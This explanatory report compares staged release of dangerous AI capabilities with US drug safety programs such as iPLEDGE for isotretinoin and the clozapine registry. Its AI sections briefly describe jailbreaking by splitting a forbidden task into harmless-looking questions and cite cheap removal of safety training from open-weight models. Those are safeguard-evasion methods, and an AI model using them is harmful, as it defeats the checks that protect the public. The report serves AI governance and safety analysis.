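# Moving dangerous AI capabilities from restricted access to general release: evidence from drug controls and AI releases

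## Restricted access, safeguards and general release

Some AI models have capabilities that are useful to many people but that a few could use to cause harm. For example, a model that finds security flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair the software and criminals who want to break in. A company with such a model can keep it in-house, offer it under restricted access (only to users whom the company or a regulator has vetted), or choose general release, which lets any ordinary customer use it. General release usually comes with safeguards, which are measures that limit harmful use, such as automated filters and monitoring. Graduation is the decision to move a capability from restricted access to general release.

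Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, faced this choice in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. According to the newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the model found "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities in about a month of testing, including one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone undetected for 27 years. When Anthropic announced the model, about 99 percent of the vulnerabilities still needed repair, and the company had not yet reported how many it had confirmed. Anthropic gave access to a consortium of large technology companies, a bank and more than 40 other organizations, and funded $100 million of their usage, so that they could repair their code before a similar model reached everyone, but companies outside the consortium could not run the model on their own code.

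### The range of access

Withholding, vetting and releasing are points on a longer scale. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels, from fully closed systems to fully open ones. Much of the scale depends on who holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers can offer the model through a website or an API, which lets customers' software send it requests. If the provider publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model independently. For a dangerous capability, five arrangements matter most.

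| Access | Who can use what | What the provider can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff only | All access, unless someone leaks or steals the weights |
| Vetted users | Approved people or organizations, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Any user's access |
| Output-only tools | Customers get the results of a fixed task, such as a scan of their own code, and cannot send the model other requests | The tool, but not results already delivered |
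| General release with safeguards | Any customer, through the provider's servers | An account, a feature or the whole model |
| Open weights | Anyone, on their own computers | Nothing that users have already downloaded |

The output-only tool is the least familiar of these. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving cyber defenders better access to AI, proposes research on restricting a general-purpose model to specific defensive functions. A customer who buys a flaw scanner would then not get a model that can also discuss weapon design. Biology has a similar arrangement in the trusted research environment, a secure facility for sensitive data. Approved researchers send their code to the data. The scheme in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) lets outputs leave only if they pass a risk check, so a reviewer could hold back a dangerous genetic sequence but release a summary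 statistic.

Open weights are the only form of access that a provider cannot reverse. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that a provider hosting a model can monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse or discontinue the model. The provider can do none of this with a downloaded copy, and whoever holds that copy can also remove the safety training. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that removed it from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing.

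The provider of a hosted model can revoke a user's access, but it cannot recall an attack program the user has already received. Vetted users can share their passwords. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, notes the difficulty of verifying researchers' intent as well as their identity before giving them access. Weights can also leak. In 2022, Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion before publishing the weights, but according to Solaiman they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

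Providers can widen access in steps. The developer of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, cited dual-use risks and first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then offered broader access through an API. The developer could still have withdrawn access until it published the full weights, which, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), it did only after completing its safety evaluations.

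Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put the difference between access levels into a formula. For each route of attack they multiply three quantities:

*expected yearly harm = N × P × h*

*N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the harm from one success. They calculate this with and without AI for each route, then add up the differences. The sum is the extra harm from AI when the model is available to the public through an API. They then multiply it by an exposure factor *s*, which is 1 for a public API, below 1 for vetted access, and possibly above 1 for open weights.

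Suppose the extra harm under public access came to $1 billion a year and *s* for vetted users were 0.2. Restricted access would then permit $200 million of harm a year, and graduation would add $800 million. The provider would have to weigh that increase against the benefit to all the people it had been turning away. The decision depends heavily on *s*, but Anterola and colleagues set its values by their own judgment, for illustration, and describe the evidence on the effectiveness of release conditions as the weakest in their model.

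### Safeguards and their errors

A common safeguard is a classifier, a separate automated system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous, such as a request for code to shut down a water plant's pumps. The provider can then refuse the request or use a fallback, which sends it to a less capable model, such as an older one that cannot write the code. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for example by splitting a forbidden task into a dozen questions that each look harmless. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful tasks.

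Classifiers make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier blocks, such as a nurse's question about how anthrax spreads. A false negative is a harmful request that gets through, such as a request for help growing anthrax that the user has disguised as a question about brewing. False positives add to a safeguard's burden, which is all the difficulty it causes legitimate users, including delay, refusals, paperwork and lost access.

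Harmful requests are rare, so even a fairly accurate classifier can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful and the classifier is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds. It blocks 95 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it blocks only about 1,000 harmless ones. OpenAI faced a similar problem in 2019 when it tried to detect machine-written text. It estimated that a working detector would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate, but the methods of the time reached only the low to mid 90s.

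Uplift is the ability to cause harm that a model gives someone beyond what other available tools provide. A model that repeats a recipe from a library book gives no uplift, but one that identifies the mistake behind a novice's last three failures may give a lot. Any estimate of uplift depends on the baseline. In Anterola and colleagues' classification, the baseline for Google DeepMind's threshold for dangerous cyber capability is a world without generative AI. OpenAI's thresholds describe what the model can do without specifying a baseline.

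The same capability can look minor when the baseline includes rival models. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, and that open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Measured against those rivals, the release added little. But if every developer reasons this way, the combined effect of their releases can be large.

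### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019, was an early test of gradual release. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model's weights, training data and training code because of the risk of deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It first published a version less than a tenth the size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI then reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although research partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues acknowledged in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that their monitoring of public forums could miss states and sophisticated criminal groups, and that motivated actors could replicate the model anyway.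 The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions, but OpenAI could not withdraw any weights once it had published them.

### US drug controls

Medicine has a much longer record than AI of restricting dangerous products and then reconsidering the restrictions. US drug programs have run for decades, and their operators have counted outcomes such as pregnancies during treatment. The largest program of its kind, for the acne drug isotretinoin, enrolls more than 300,000 new patients a year, according to *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA has also loosened or ended some programs. The comparison with AI is limited, partly because patients rarely try to defeat a drug's safeguards in order to hurt strangers.

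The US places each controlled drug in one of five legal classes, called schedules, from I (strictest) to V, based on eight factors, including its potential for abuse. A drug's schedule affects how doctors may prescribe it, what records its handlers must keep and the penalties for selling it illegally.

A Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) is a safety program that the FDA can require for a particular drug beyond its ordinary labeling. Congress enacted its legal basis, the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies* section, on September 27, 2007, and it took effect 180 days later. The FDA may require a REMS if one is necessary to ensure that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The agency must consider how many people are likely to use the drug, how serious their disease is, how much the drug is likely to help, how long treatment lasts, and whether the drug is a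 new molecular entity. It must also consider how serious the possible harms are and how often they occur among likely users even without the drug. This background rate is equivalent to the no-AI baseline in an estimate of uplift.

The strictest requirements are the elements to assure safe use. The FDA can impose them on an effective drug only if it would otherwise have to refuse approval or withdraw the drug, so in law they are a means of keeping a dangerous medicine available. They can include:

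- training or certification for prescribers, and certification for pharmacies
- dispensing only in certain settings, such as hospitals
- proof of safe conditions before dispensing, such as a laboratory result
- monitoring of each patient, or enrollment in a registry

The law also requires the elements to be proportionate to the specific risk and not to unduly obstruct access, particularly for patients who have life-threatening diseases or live far from care. Where practicable, the elements must match those for other drugs with similar risks, so clinics don't have to learn a new procedure for each product.

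The manufacturer designs and runs the program, and the FDA approves it. The manufacturer must also assess whether the program is meeting each of its goals, at least by 18 months, by three years and in the seventh year. The company selling the drug therefore reports on its own safeguards, but FDA staff review each report and decide whether the program needs changes, according to the agency's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about REMS*.

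The FDA can demand changes to a REMS at any time, normally giving the manufacturer 120 days to propose them. It can add, modify or remove elements, including to reduce the burden on the health system even if the drug's risks seem unchanged. The manufacturer can propose changes too. If new safety information emerges about an approved drug that has no REMS, the FDA can impose one. By its own count, the agency has approved nearly 300 REMS programs and more than 700 modifications since 2008.

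Evidence from patients led the FDA to end or relax its safety programs for the endothelin receptor antagonists, a family of drugs that includes several for high blood pressure in the lungs. The programs included pregnancy-related requirements because the drugs harmed fetuses in animal studies. The agency then followed reports of patients who took the drugs while pregnant. According to the FDA's *Endothelin Receptor Antagonist REMS Information*, two decades of human data did not show the pattern of malformations that the animal studies had suggested. In April 2025 the agency ended the programs for ambrisentan, macitentan and aprocitentan but kept the warning against use in pregnancy on their labels. For bosentan and sparsentan, it removed the pregnancy requirements and kept those concerning liver damage.

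A safety program can also become less burdensome while the drug remains just as dangerous. On November 23, 2026, the FDA told the makers of thalidomide and two related cancer drugs, all of which carry a risk of severe birth defects, to ease their programs. OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026) reports that some patients will be able to test for pregnancy at home instead of visiting a clinic, and that patients will no longer have to complete a survey before treatment. Patients must still test as often as before, and pharmacies still cannot dispense the drugs without a confirmed negative result. The FDA set no deadline, and the existing programs remain in force until it approves the changes.

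## Isotretinoin: a check before every prescription

Isotretinoin is a capsule for severe acne that Hoffmann-La Roche first sold as Accutane in 1982. Most patients need only one course, lasting 15 to 20 weeks. Many of the people who want the drug are women in their teens and twenties, but it can cause severe defects of the brain, face and heart in a fetus, at any dose and after even a short exposure. *Isotretinoin Background and Regulatory History* (Epps, 2023) describes 36 exposed pregnancies that researchers in the 1980s followed as they progressed. Eight ended in miscarriage and five in a malformed infant.

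US regulators and manufacturers tried four kinds of control on isotretinoin, from a printed warning to a computer system that can block individual prescriptions. They also collected data on how doctors and patients behaved under each control.

### From a warning label to a registry

Animal studies led Roche to expect that isotretinoin would cause birth defects, and it warned against pregnancy on the package insert and in a patient brochure. By October 1983 it had received seven reports of fetal malformations, as Abroms, Maibach and colleagues (2006) recount in *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* The company put the warning in bold type, wrote to doctors and sent pharmacists red stickers for the bottles, but the reports continued.

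In 1988 Roche started the Pregnancy Prevention Program, which relied on education. Before prescribing, a doctor was supposed to obtain a signed consent form and a negative pregnancy test, and have the patient choose two reliable forms of birth control. The package insert called these steps requirements, but nobody enforced them.

In September 2000 an FDA advisory committee reviewed the results. In a Roche-sponsored survey, 99 percent of women recalled hearing that they should avoid pregnancy, yet 36 percent had not taken a pregnancy test before starting the drug. The women had volunteered for the survey, so they may have been more careful than the average patient. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tough restrictions have not stopped Accutane pregnancies* cites a Roche survey of 300,000 women treated in the 1990s, in which a smaller share, 25 percent, had not been tested. But a third of the women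 who were tested started the drug without knowing the result.

The next program, in October 2001, was the System to Manage Accutane-Related Teratogenicity (SMART). Doctors put a yellow sticker on each prescription to certify that the patient had received counseling and taken her pregnancy tests. Pharmacists could fill only prescriptions with a sticker, but they could not see the test results. By 2004, the FDA reports, well over 90 percent of prescriptions had a sticker, but about 9 percent of the women who received a stickered prescription said they had not had a pregnancy test.

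Other results were worse. Abroms and colleagues report that 34 percent of women at risk of pregnancy had not had both required tests, and that 54 percent of those who were sexually active did not use two forms of birth control. The pregnancy rate was not much lower than under the 1988 program. Makers of generic isotretinoin ran similar programs of their own, with no central record of patients.

The FDA's advisers recommended a single program that would register every patient, doctor and pharmacy and tie each prescription to a pregnancy test. The FDA approved that program, iPLEDGE, in August 2005, and it took full effect on March 1, 2006. From then on, a pharmacist needed a new authorization number from a central computer system for every prescription, so a woman who skipped her pregnancy test could no longer get the drug legally.

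### One month in iPLEDGE

Suppose a 22-year-old woman is in her third month of treatment under the rules that applied before the pandemic. To start the drug, she had to enroll, test negative, use two forms of birth control for at least 30 days and then test negative again. Each month since then, she has had to go through these steps:

1. She has a pregnancy test at a certified laboratory. A seven-day window opens on the day she gives the sample.
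2. Her doctor counsels her, then enters the test result and her two forms of birth control in the system.
3. She logs in, answers questions about birth defects and contraception, and enters her two forms of birth control. Her main method has to match the one her doctor entered.
4. The pharmacist requests an authorization number, which the system issues only if every entry is complete.
5. She collects up to 30 days' supply before the window closes. If she is late, the pharmacist cancels the authorization and returns the capsules to stock.

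Isotretinoin prescriptions cannot be refilled. A patient can commit to abstinence instead of using two contraceptives, and abstinence was the most common primary choice in 2021.

Men, and women who cannot become pregnant, make up about half of all patients. They skip the tests and the questions, but under the same rules they still had to enroll and see a doctor every month, and the doctor had to confirm in the system that the counseling had taken place. The FDA review team gave two reasons for keeping controls on them. Pharmacists can't tell from a name who is at risk, and patients sometimes share leftover capsules, which is why the 30-day limit applies to everyone.

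The system can confirm that a doctor has entered a negative pregnancy test, but not that a couple used a condom. A doctor could also avoid most of its steps by registering a woman as unable to become pregnant. In 2016 the manufacturers added a notice to the doctors' screens to deter this, according to IPMG's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* (2023), a briefing from the group of seven companies that sell the drug.

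Patients complied much less with pregnancy testing once iPLEDGE had no more prescriptions to withhold. Isotretinoin remains dangerous to a fetus for a month after the last dose, so iPLEDGE also called for a test at the end of treatment and another 30 days later. About 80 percent of patients who finished a course in 2021 did not complete these tests, although 83 percent had correctly answered a question about them. In the same period, 16 women conceived within 30 days of stopping the drug.

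### Pregnancies during the program

In March 2023 the FDA published data from five reporting periods, the first of which began in March 2017. The last period covers only about nine months because the manufacturers were changing computer systems. The pregnancy rates in the table are calculated from the FDA's counts, and the prescriptions include those for men.

| Reporting period | Prescriptions authorized | Pregnancies reported | Pregnancies per 10,000 prescriptions | Prescriptions dispensed without authorization |
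|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 to February 2018 | 1,550,229 | 185 | 1.2 | 316 |
| March 2018 to February 2019 | 1,760,803 | 182 | 1.0 | 147 |
| March 2019 to February 2020 | 1,916,531 | 186 | 1.0 | 110 |
| March 2020 to February 2021 | 2,049,946 | 189 | 0.9 | 217 |
| March to December 10, 2021 | 1,833,708 | 184 | 1.0 | 224 |

The FDA put the rate at 0.6 to 0.9 pregnancies per 1,000 women who could become pregnant and had received at least one authorization. It called the yearly number of pregnancies stable, at 182 to 189. That comparison treats a nine-month period as a full year, which would have had about 235 pregnancies at the same pace. But prescriptions were also rising, and the number of pregnancies per prescription hardly changed.

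Pharmacies dispensed only 0.6 to 2 of every 10,000 prescriptions without the system's authorization. Under SMART, by contrast, about one in eleven women with a stickered prescription had not had a pregnancy test.

The second pregnancy test also found pregnancies that the first one missed. In each period, 20 to 48 women tested negative when they enrolled and positive about a month later, before they had received any isotretinoin. IPMG counts at least 516 such cases in the program's first 16 years. Under SMART, women had also been asked to take two tests, and about two-thirds of those at risk did, so some of these pregnancies would probably have been found without iPLEDGE.

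The monthly checks were less useful once treatment had begun. Between 62 and 72 percent of the women in the pregnancy registry conceived while taking the drug. A monthly test cannot prevent these pregnancies but can only shorten exposure to the drug, and the median exposure was still 16 to 17 days. Steven Feldman, who wrote the opposing view in the article by Abroms and colleagues, made this objection in 2006. He also wondered whether frequent testing might make some patients careless, because they would assume that catching a pregnancy early protects the fetus.

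Lack of knowledge does not seem to have been the main problem. In 2021, more than 96 percent of the women who became pregnant had passed the monthly questions on their first attempt. Doctors most often attributed the pregnancies to patients not using two methods of birth control, not staying abstinent, or using contraception that failed. To get the drug, these women had to tell the system they were using two methods or abstaining.

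These reasons come from incomplete records. In the last period, the registry had no data on the causes of 95 of the 184 pregnancies, and only 59 women agreed to an interview. The interviews are voluntary and long, and some patients may not want to discuss a pregnancy with a drug company's contractor.

The registry has even less information about the children. Of 2,720 pregnancies since the program began, it recorded 1,263 abortions and 124 live births, and it lost track of 919.

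### Comparisons with earlier programs

These figures don't show how many women would have become pregnant without iPLEDGE, but two independent studies compared the program with what came before it.

In a 2019 paper in *JAMA Dermatology*, Tkachenko and colleagues found 6,740 pregnancies among women taking isotretinoin from 1997 to 2017 in the FDA's database of adverse drug events. Reports peaked at 768 in 2006, the year iPLEDGE took full effect, and ranged from 218 to 310 a year after 2011, according to Harvard Gazette's *Study finds high-risk pregnancies persist despite screening*.

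The fall in reported pregnancies after 2006 could have causes other than iPLEDGE. Teenage pregnancy was declining across the country, and more women were using long-term birth control and emergency contraception. The count also depends on whether doctors, patients and companies report pregnancies to the database. A new program that looks for pregnancies could have raised the count in 2006 even if the true number was falling. Later, doctors may have tired of filing reports, as Arielle Nagler suggested in an editorial that MDedge's *iPledge* summarizes.

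The calculated rates also don't show whether iPLEDGE worked better than SMART. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the risk of pregnancy under iPLEDGE was 0.65 percent in 2006 and 0.33 percent in 2009, compared with 0.29 percent in a separate study of SMART. The iPLEDGE rates are higher, but the two studies used different records, and either could have missed pregnancies.

Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, could check its own patients' charts instead of waiting for reports. *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure* (Shin, Cheetham and colleagues, 2011) covers 8,344 women who filled isotretinoin prescriptions at Kaiser in California between March 2004 and February 2008. The fetal exposure rate was 3.11 per 1,000 courses of treatment under SMART and 2.67 under iPLEDGE. That difference could easily be due to chance (P = .69), although *Isotretinoin; A review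 on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* wrongly calls it significant.

With only 29 exposures in 9,912 courses, the study was too small to rule out a large effect. Shin and colleagues estimated that the risk was 24 percent lower under iPLEDGE than under SMART, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 64 percent lower to 61 percent higher. Kaiser also had its own program, which recorded a pregnancy test each time a patient received the drug, according to *A risk management program aimed at preventing fetal exposure to isotretinoin* (2011). If that program was already running under SMART, iPLEDGE could add less at Kaiser than elsewhere.

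Neither study had a control group. The FDA applied iPLEDGE to the whole country at once, so researchers could only compare one period with another. If the program had started in some states a year earlier than in others, they could have separated its effect from national trends.

The manufacturers offered two other comparisons. The first was with American women aged 15 to 44 in general, who had 45 unintended pregnancies per 1,000 in 2011. Over a four-month course, that would be about 15 per 1,000, still far above iPLEDGE's rate of less than 1. But isotretinoin patients are not typical, since many are teenagers and all have agreed to avoid pregnancy for a few months. IPMG itself says that direct comparison is not possible.

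The second comparison was with Canada, whose program asks for consent, two tests and two forms of birth control but has no system to monitor compliance. IPMG puts the Canadian rate at 16 to 24 pregnancies per 1,000 patients during treatment. A paper on press coverage of the same research, *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability*, gives a rate during treatment of 3.1 to 6.2 per 1,000, which reaches 24.9 only when the follow-up includes up to 42 more weeks. The lower range is still several times the rate in the iPLEDGE registry, but the Canadian researchers did not depend on patients and doctors to report pregnancies, as that registry does. The lower range is also close to the 2.67 per 1,000 courses that Shin and colleagues found in Kaiser's charts under iPLEDGE.

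There is therefore good evidence that iPLEDGE got more women tested and kept the drug from some who were already pregnant. It is still unknown whether the program reduced the number who became pregnant during treatment. In 2011 the chair of an FDA advisory meeting suggested that the program might already have "maximized our ability to control people", and that some failures were inevitable unless the FDA banned the drug.

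### Denials, delays and lost patients

Doctors complained about iPLEDGE from the start. Some dermatologists said it took up to twice as much time as SMART, according to HMP Global Learning Network, a trade publisher. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a study of 418 patients in which 30 percent of white patients and 44 percent of non-white patients delayed, interrupted or ended treatment early because of the program's logistics.

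In the year to February 2021, iPLEDGE authorized about 2 million prescriptions and issued nearly 3.3 million denials. One prescription can be denied several times, once for each missing item. The most common reason was a patient not answering the monthly questions, followed by a doctor not confirming the counseling. Positive pregnancy tests accounted for fewer than 150 denials in any period. Measured against the harm that iPLEDGE exists to prevent, nearly all the denials were false positives, although a login or a phone call could clear many of them.

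Some of this burden fell on people who could not become pregnant. In the year to February 2023, between 72 and 78 percent of their denials occurred because a doctor had not confirmed counseling.

The most burdensome rule for women starting treatment was the 19-day lockout. A woman who missed her first seven-day window had to wait until at least 19 days after her pregnancy test before she could take another. She might have conceived just before or after the first test, and a test can't detect a conception from the last few days. The rule applied only to first prescriptions, because a woman who became pregnant while taking the drug would already have exposed the fetus.

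The lockout affected 15 to 20 percent of women starting treatment. From March 2017, the FDA counted 173,311 lockouts and 12 pregnancies detected during them, or about one pregnancy per 14,400 lockouts. Even after the delay, the earliest possible retest would detect only an estimated 40 to 66 percent of new pregnancies in women with regular cycles.

The lockout was stricter when iPLEDGE began. It lasted 23 days and applied to everyone, so even a man who reached the pharmacy a day late could miss more than three weeks of treatment. The manufacturers removed it for men in October 2006, at the FDA's direction, and for women's prescriptions after the first in 2007.

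Prescriptions to women aged 13 to 45 fell after iPLEDGE began, according to a study of insurance claims from 2004 to 2008 described in *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy*. Contraceptive use among women taking the drug rose slightly at first but changed little over time. Fewer prescriptions mean fewer exposed pregnancies, even if the remaining patients are no more careful. Some of the women who went without the drug may have had mild acne and little need for it, but others may have been left with scars it could have prevented. Some may have bought it online without a prescription, which Abroms and colleagues feared in 2006.

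The fall did not last. Pharmacies filled about 504,000 isotretinoin prescriptions for women and girls in 2013 and just over a million in 2022.

### The system failure of December 2021

Every isotretinoin prescription needed a number from the same system, iPLEDGE, so a computer problem could stop treatment nationwide. In 2021 the company that ran iPLEDGE decided, at fairly short notice, to stop supporting it. The manufacturers hired another company, shut the system down over a weekend and opened the new version on December 13.

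They changed several other things at the same time. Pharmacists could no longer get authorizations through their usual software and had to use the iPLEDGE website or call center. Doctors had to assign each current patient to one of two new risk categories when they first logged in.

Many users could not log in. The old system had encrypted its passwords, so the manufacturers could not transfer them, and other user data did not merge correctly. Doctors, pharmacists and patients called the help line, which could not keep up. Pharmacists had no authorization numbers, so patients who had met the requirements could not get their capsules.

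A month later, most users had access again, but the problem was not over. According to the FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* page, the agency had proposed two temporary solutions, but the manufacturers said they could not put either in place quickly. By the autumn of 2022, doctors rated the new system about as highly as the old one, at just under 5 out of 7.

The failure led the FDA's staff to review every requirement in the program and ask which ones they could relax without making the drug more dangerous.

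### Home tests and the end of the lockout

By then iPLEDGE had loosened one of its main rules because of the pandemic. In March 2020 the FDA said that patients in some drug programs could skip required laboratory visits, and iPLEDGE began to accept home pregnancy tests. A patient told her doctor the result and the date, and the doctor entered them in the system.

The number of pregnancies per prescription stayed about the same, as the last two rows of the table show. This is limited evidence for home testing, because the system did not record where a patient took her test. Of the 184 women whose pregnancies the registry recorded in 2021, 66 said they had used a home test. Nobody knows how many of the other women in the program used one, so the FDA could not compare the risk of pregnancy with and without home testing.

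Some patients also falsified their test results. At one large institution, 15.7 percent of 89 patients who used home tests had done so. In published cases, patients sent in stock photographs from the internet, used the same picture month after month, or edited an old one.

The FDA's reviewers therefore advised against home tests in March 2023. They were willing to let doctors test patients in their own offices, where a simple urine test has little risk of error. They also proposed that doctors record counseling less often, or not at all, for patients who could not become pregnant. They asked the advisory committees what to do about the 19-day lockout. IPMG, the group of companies selling the drug, wanted to keep both the lockout and the certified laboratories, which were tighter controls than the agency eventually chose.

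In October 2023 the FDA announced that it would not object to home pregnancy tests during and after treatment. On November 30, after considering the committees' advice and public comments, it told the manufacturers to add this option to the program, drop the lockout, and, for patients who could not become pregnant, require a record of counseling only at enrollment.

All tests before treatment still had to take place in a medical setting, such as a doctor's office. Because of a false result at that stage, a pregnant woman could start the drug, whereas a later test can only limit an exposure that has already begun. Doctors who accept home tests must also take steps to prevent falsified results.

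The manufacturers had six months to submit their proposal, but the FDA did not approve the changes until February 9, 2026, more than two years after it ordered them. The changes were to take effect 180 days later, in August. Patients could use home tests in the meantime because the agency had promised not to enforce the old rule.

The approval notice gives no pregnancy figures for the years of home testing. The data the FDA presented in 2023 end on December 10, 2021, and no published study appears to have compared pregnancy rates before and after the agency permanently allowed home testing. In 2023 the FDA also ordered the manufacturers to stop collecting data on pregnancy and fetal outcomes, which the reviewers considered incomplete and of little further use for a drug whose effects are well known. The registry will still record exposed pregnancies and their causes, but not what happens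 to the children.

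## Clozapine: a mandatory registry removed

Clozapine is an antipsychotic for severe schizophrenia, and the only one the FDA has approved for patients who still have symptoms on other antipsychotics, roughly a fifth to a third of people with schizophrenia. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a dangerous fall in the white blood cells that fight infection. From 1989 the FDA required doctors, pharmacies and patients to join a registry that tracked patients' blood tests. It ended this requirement in 2025, although its reviewers had concluded that the risk of severe neutropenia had not changed.

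### Benefit and risk

In the trial that led to US approval, Kane and colleagues (1988) gave either clozapine or chlorpromazine, an older antipsychotic, to patients who had already tried at least three other drugs. After six weeks, 30 percent of the clozapine group had responded, compared with 4 percent of the chlorpromazine group, according to the FDA's (2024) briefing document for its review of the safety program. Meltzer and colleagues (2003) later compared clozapine with olanzapine, a newer antipsychotic, in 956 patients at high risk of suicide. Over two years, 24 percent of clozapine patients made a significant suicide attempt or needed hospital care for imminent suicide risk, compared with 32 percent of olanzapine patients.

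Doctors look for neutropenia by measuring the absolute neutrophil count (ANC), the number of neutrophils (infection-fighting cells) in a microliter of blood. For most people 1,500 or more is normal, and a count below 500 is severe neutropenia. If a test shows the count falling, the doctor can stop the drug before the patient gets a serious infection.

Regular blood testing began after nine patients in Finland died in 1975, according to *Understanding clozapine-related blood dyscrasias. Developments, genetics, ethnicity and disparity*. By the end of 1986, before testing was widespread, doctors around the world had reported 112 cases of severe neutropenia, about 35 percent of them fatal. By August 1997, with weekly tests in place, 585 cases were on record, and about 3 percent had been fatal. Some of this improvement may have other causes. Weekly tests also find patients who would have recovered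 unnoticed, which lowers the death rate among known cases. Doctors had also become better at treating infections in people with few neutrophils.

Most cases occur early in treatment. In 1997 the manufacturer Novartis analyzed 96,821 American patients and found 8.6 cases per 1,000 patient-years in the first six months, with a peak of 29.1 between the second and third months. The rate was 0.7 from six months to two years and 0.2 after three and a half years, which was still dozens of times the rate in the general population.

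The FDA considers a study from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) the most reliable recent source, because the VA's health system keeps prescriptions, blood tests and medical records together. The study, described in an addendum to the briefing document (FDA, 2024), covered 6,488 veterans who started clozapine between October 1999 and September 2023. Thirty-two developed severe neutropenia during their first continuous period of treatment. The researchers excluded seven of these cases because of chemotherapy, possible cancer or probable laboratory errors. Counting only the other 25, about 0.4 percent of patients developed severe neutropenia within a year. The rate was 8.9 per 1,000 patient-years in the first three months and eventually leveled off at one to two.

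Long-term risk was lower in Japan. *Clozapine-Associated Neutropenia among People on Clozapine in Japan* reported two cases of severe neutropenia in 11,361 patient-years after the second year of treatment, or about 0.2 per 1,000 patient-years. The VA's patients were older and often had other illnesses, and its later rates are based on a few cases. Of the four veterans who developed severe neutropenia between their fifth and eighth years, two had recently increased their dose and two had started another medicine.

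Clozapine may have contributed to the deaths of two veterans with severe neutropenia. One had no detectable neutrophils on day 23. Doctors stopped the drug, but the patient developed an infection and died 31 days later. The other had a neck infection before the neutrophil count fell. The briefing document attributes both deaths to clozapine, but the addendum describes a direct link as unlikely in the second case.

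In a study of the whole Finnish population, Rubio and colleagues (2024) found that 231 of the 14,037 people who took clozapine had severe neutropenia. Four of the 231 died within 30 days of the diagnosis, or about 3 in every 10,000 people treated.

### "No blood, no drug"

The FDA approved clozapine (Clozaril) in 1989 under a rule often called "no blood, no drug". Patients needed a white blood cell test before treatment and then every week for as long as they took the drug. Pharmacists could dispense only a limited supply at a time. Doctors, pharmacists and patients had to enroll in the manufacturer's registry, and a national list named people who had had severe neutropenia on clozapine and could not take it again.

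The FDA relaxed the testing schedule as data accumulated. In 1997 Novartis estimated that if everyone stopped testing after six months, there would be 3.6 cases per 1,000 patient-years. That was close to the rate for sulfasalazine, which doctors could prescribe without mandatory blood counts. The FDA's advisers recommended making tests optional after the first year, but the agency was more cautious and from 1998 required a test every two weeks after the first six months. In 2005 it reduced this to every four weeks for patients whose counts had been normal throughout their first year.

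Each new generic version of clozapine came with its own registry, and by 2015 there were six, according to Farchione's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024), an FDA slide presentation. Doctors and patients might have to enroll in several, depending on which company's tablets the pharmacy supplied.

### The shared program of 2015

In September 2015 the FDA approved a single REMS for every version of clozapine. It also eased the medical rules, letting doctors continue treatment at lower neutrophil counts and restart the drug after severe neutropenia if they judged that the benefits outweighed the risk. The new label set separate limits for people with benign ethnic neutropenia, a harmless inherited tendency to low counts that is common among people of African descent. The old limits had kept many people with this condition from getting clozapine.

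The manufacturers had 90 days to move about 50,000 prescribers, 28,000 pharmacies and 90,000 patient records into the new system. The data transfer went badly, the website malfunctioned, and callers waited a long time for help. Many patients could not get their tablets. In November the FDA let pharmacies dispense clozapine without the required checks, and the manufacturers then introduced the checks in stages.

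| Requirement | November 2015 | May 2016 | February 2019 | From November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient is enrolled | Not enforced | Enforced | Enforced | Not enforced |
| Latest test on file is acceptable, or the doctor approves treatment anyway | Not enforced | Enforced | Enforced | Not enforced |
| Doctor is certified | Not enforced | Not enforced | Enforced | Not enforced |
| Pharmacy is certified | Not enforced | Not enforced | Enforced | Not enforced |
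| Latest test is recent | Not enforced | Not enforced | Not enforced | Not enforced |

The last row covers the most important part of "no blood, no drug". Even in 2019, when enforcement was strictest, the system could block clozapine for a patient whose last recorded count was too low, but not for one who had skipped tests for months. In August 2016 the manufacturers had estimated that 52 percent of patients would not receive clozapine if the system required a current result. Many of these patients may have had a normal result that their doctor had not entered.

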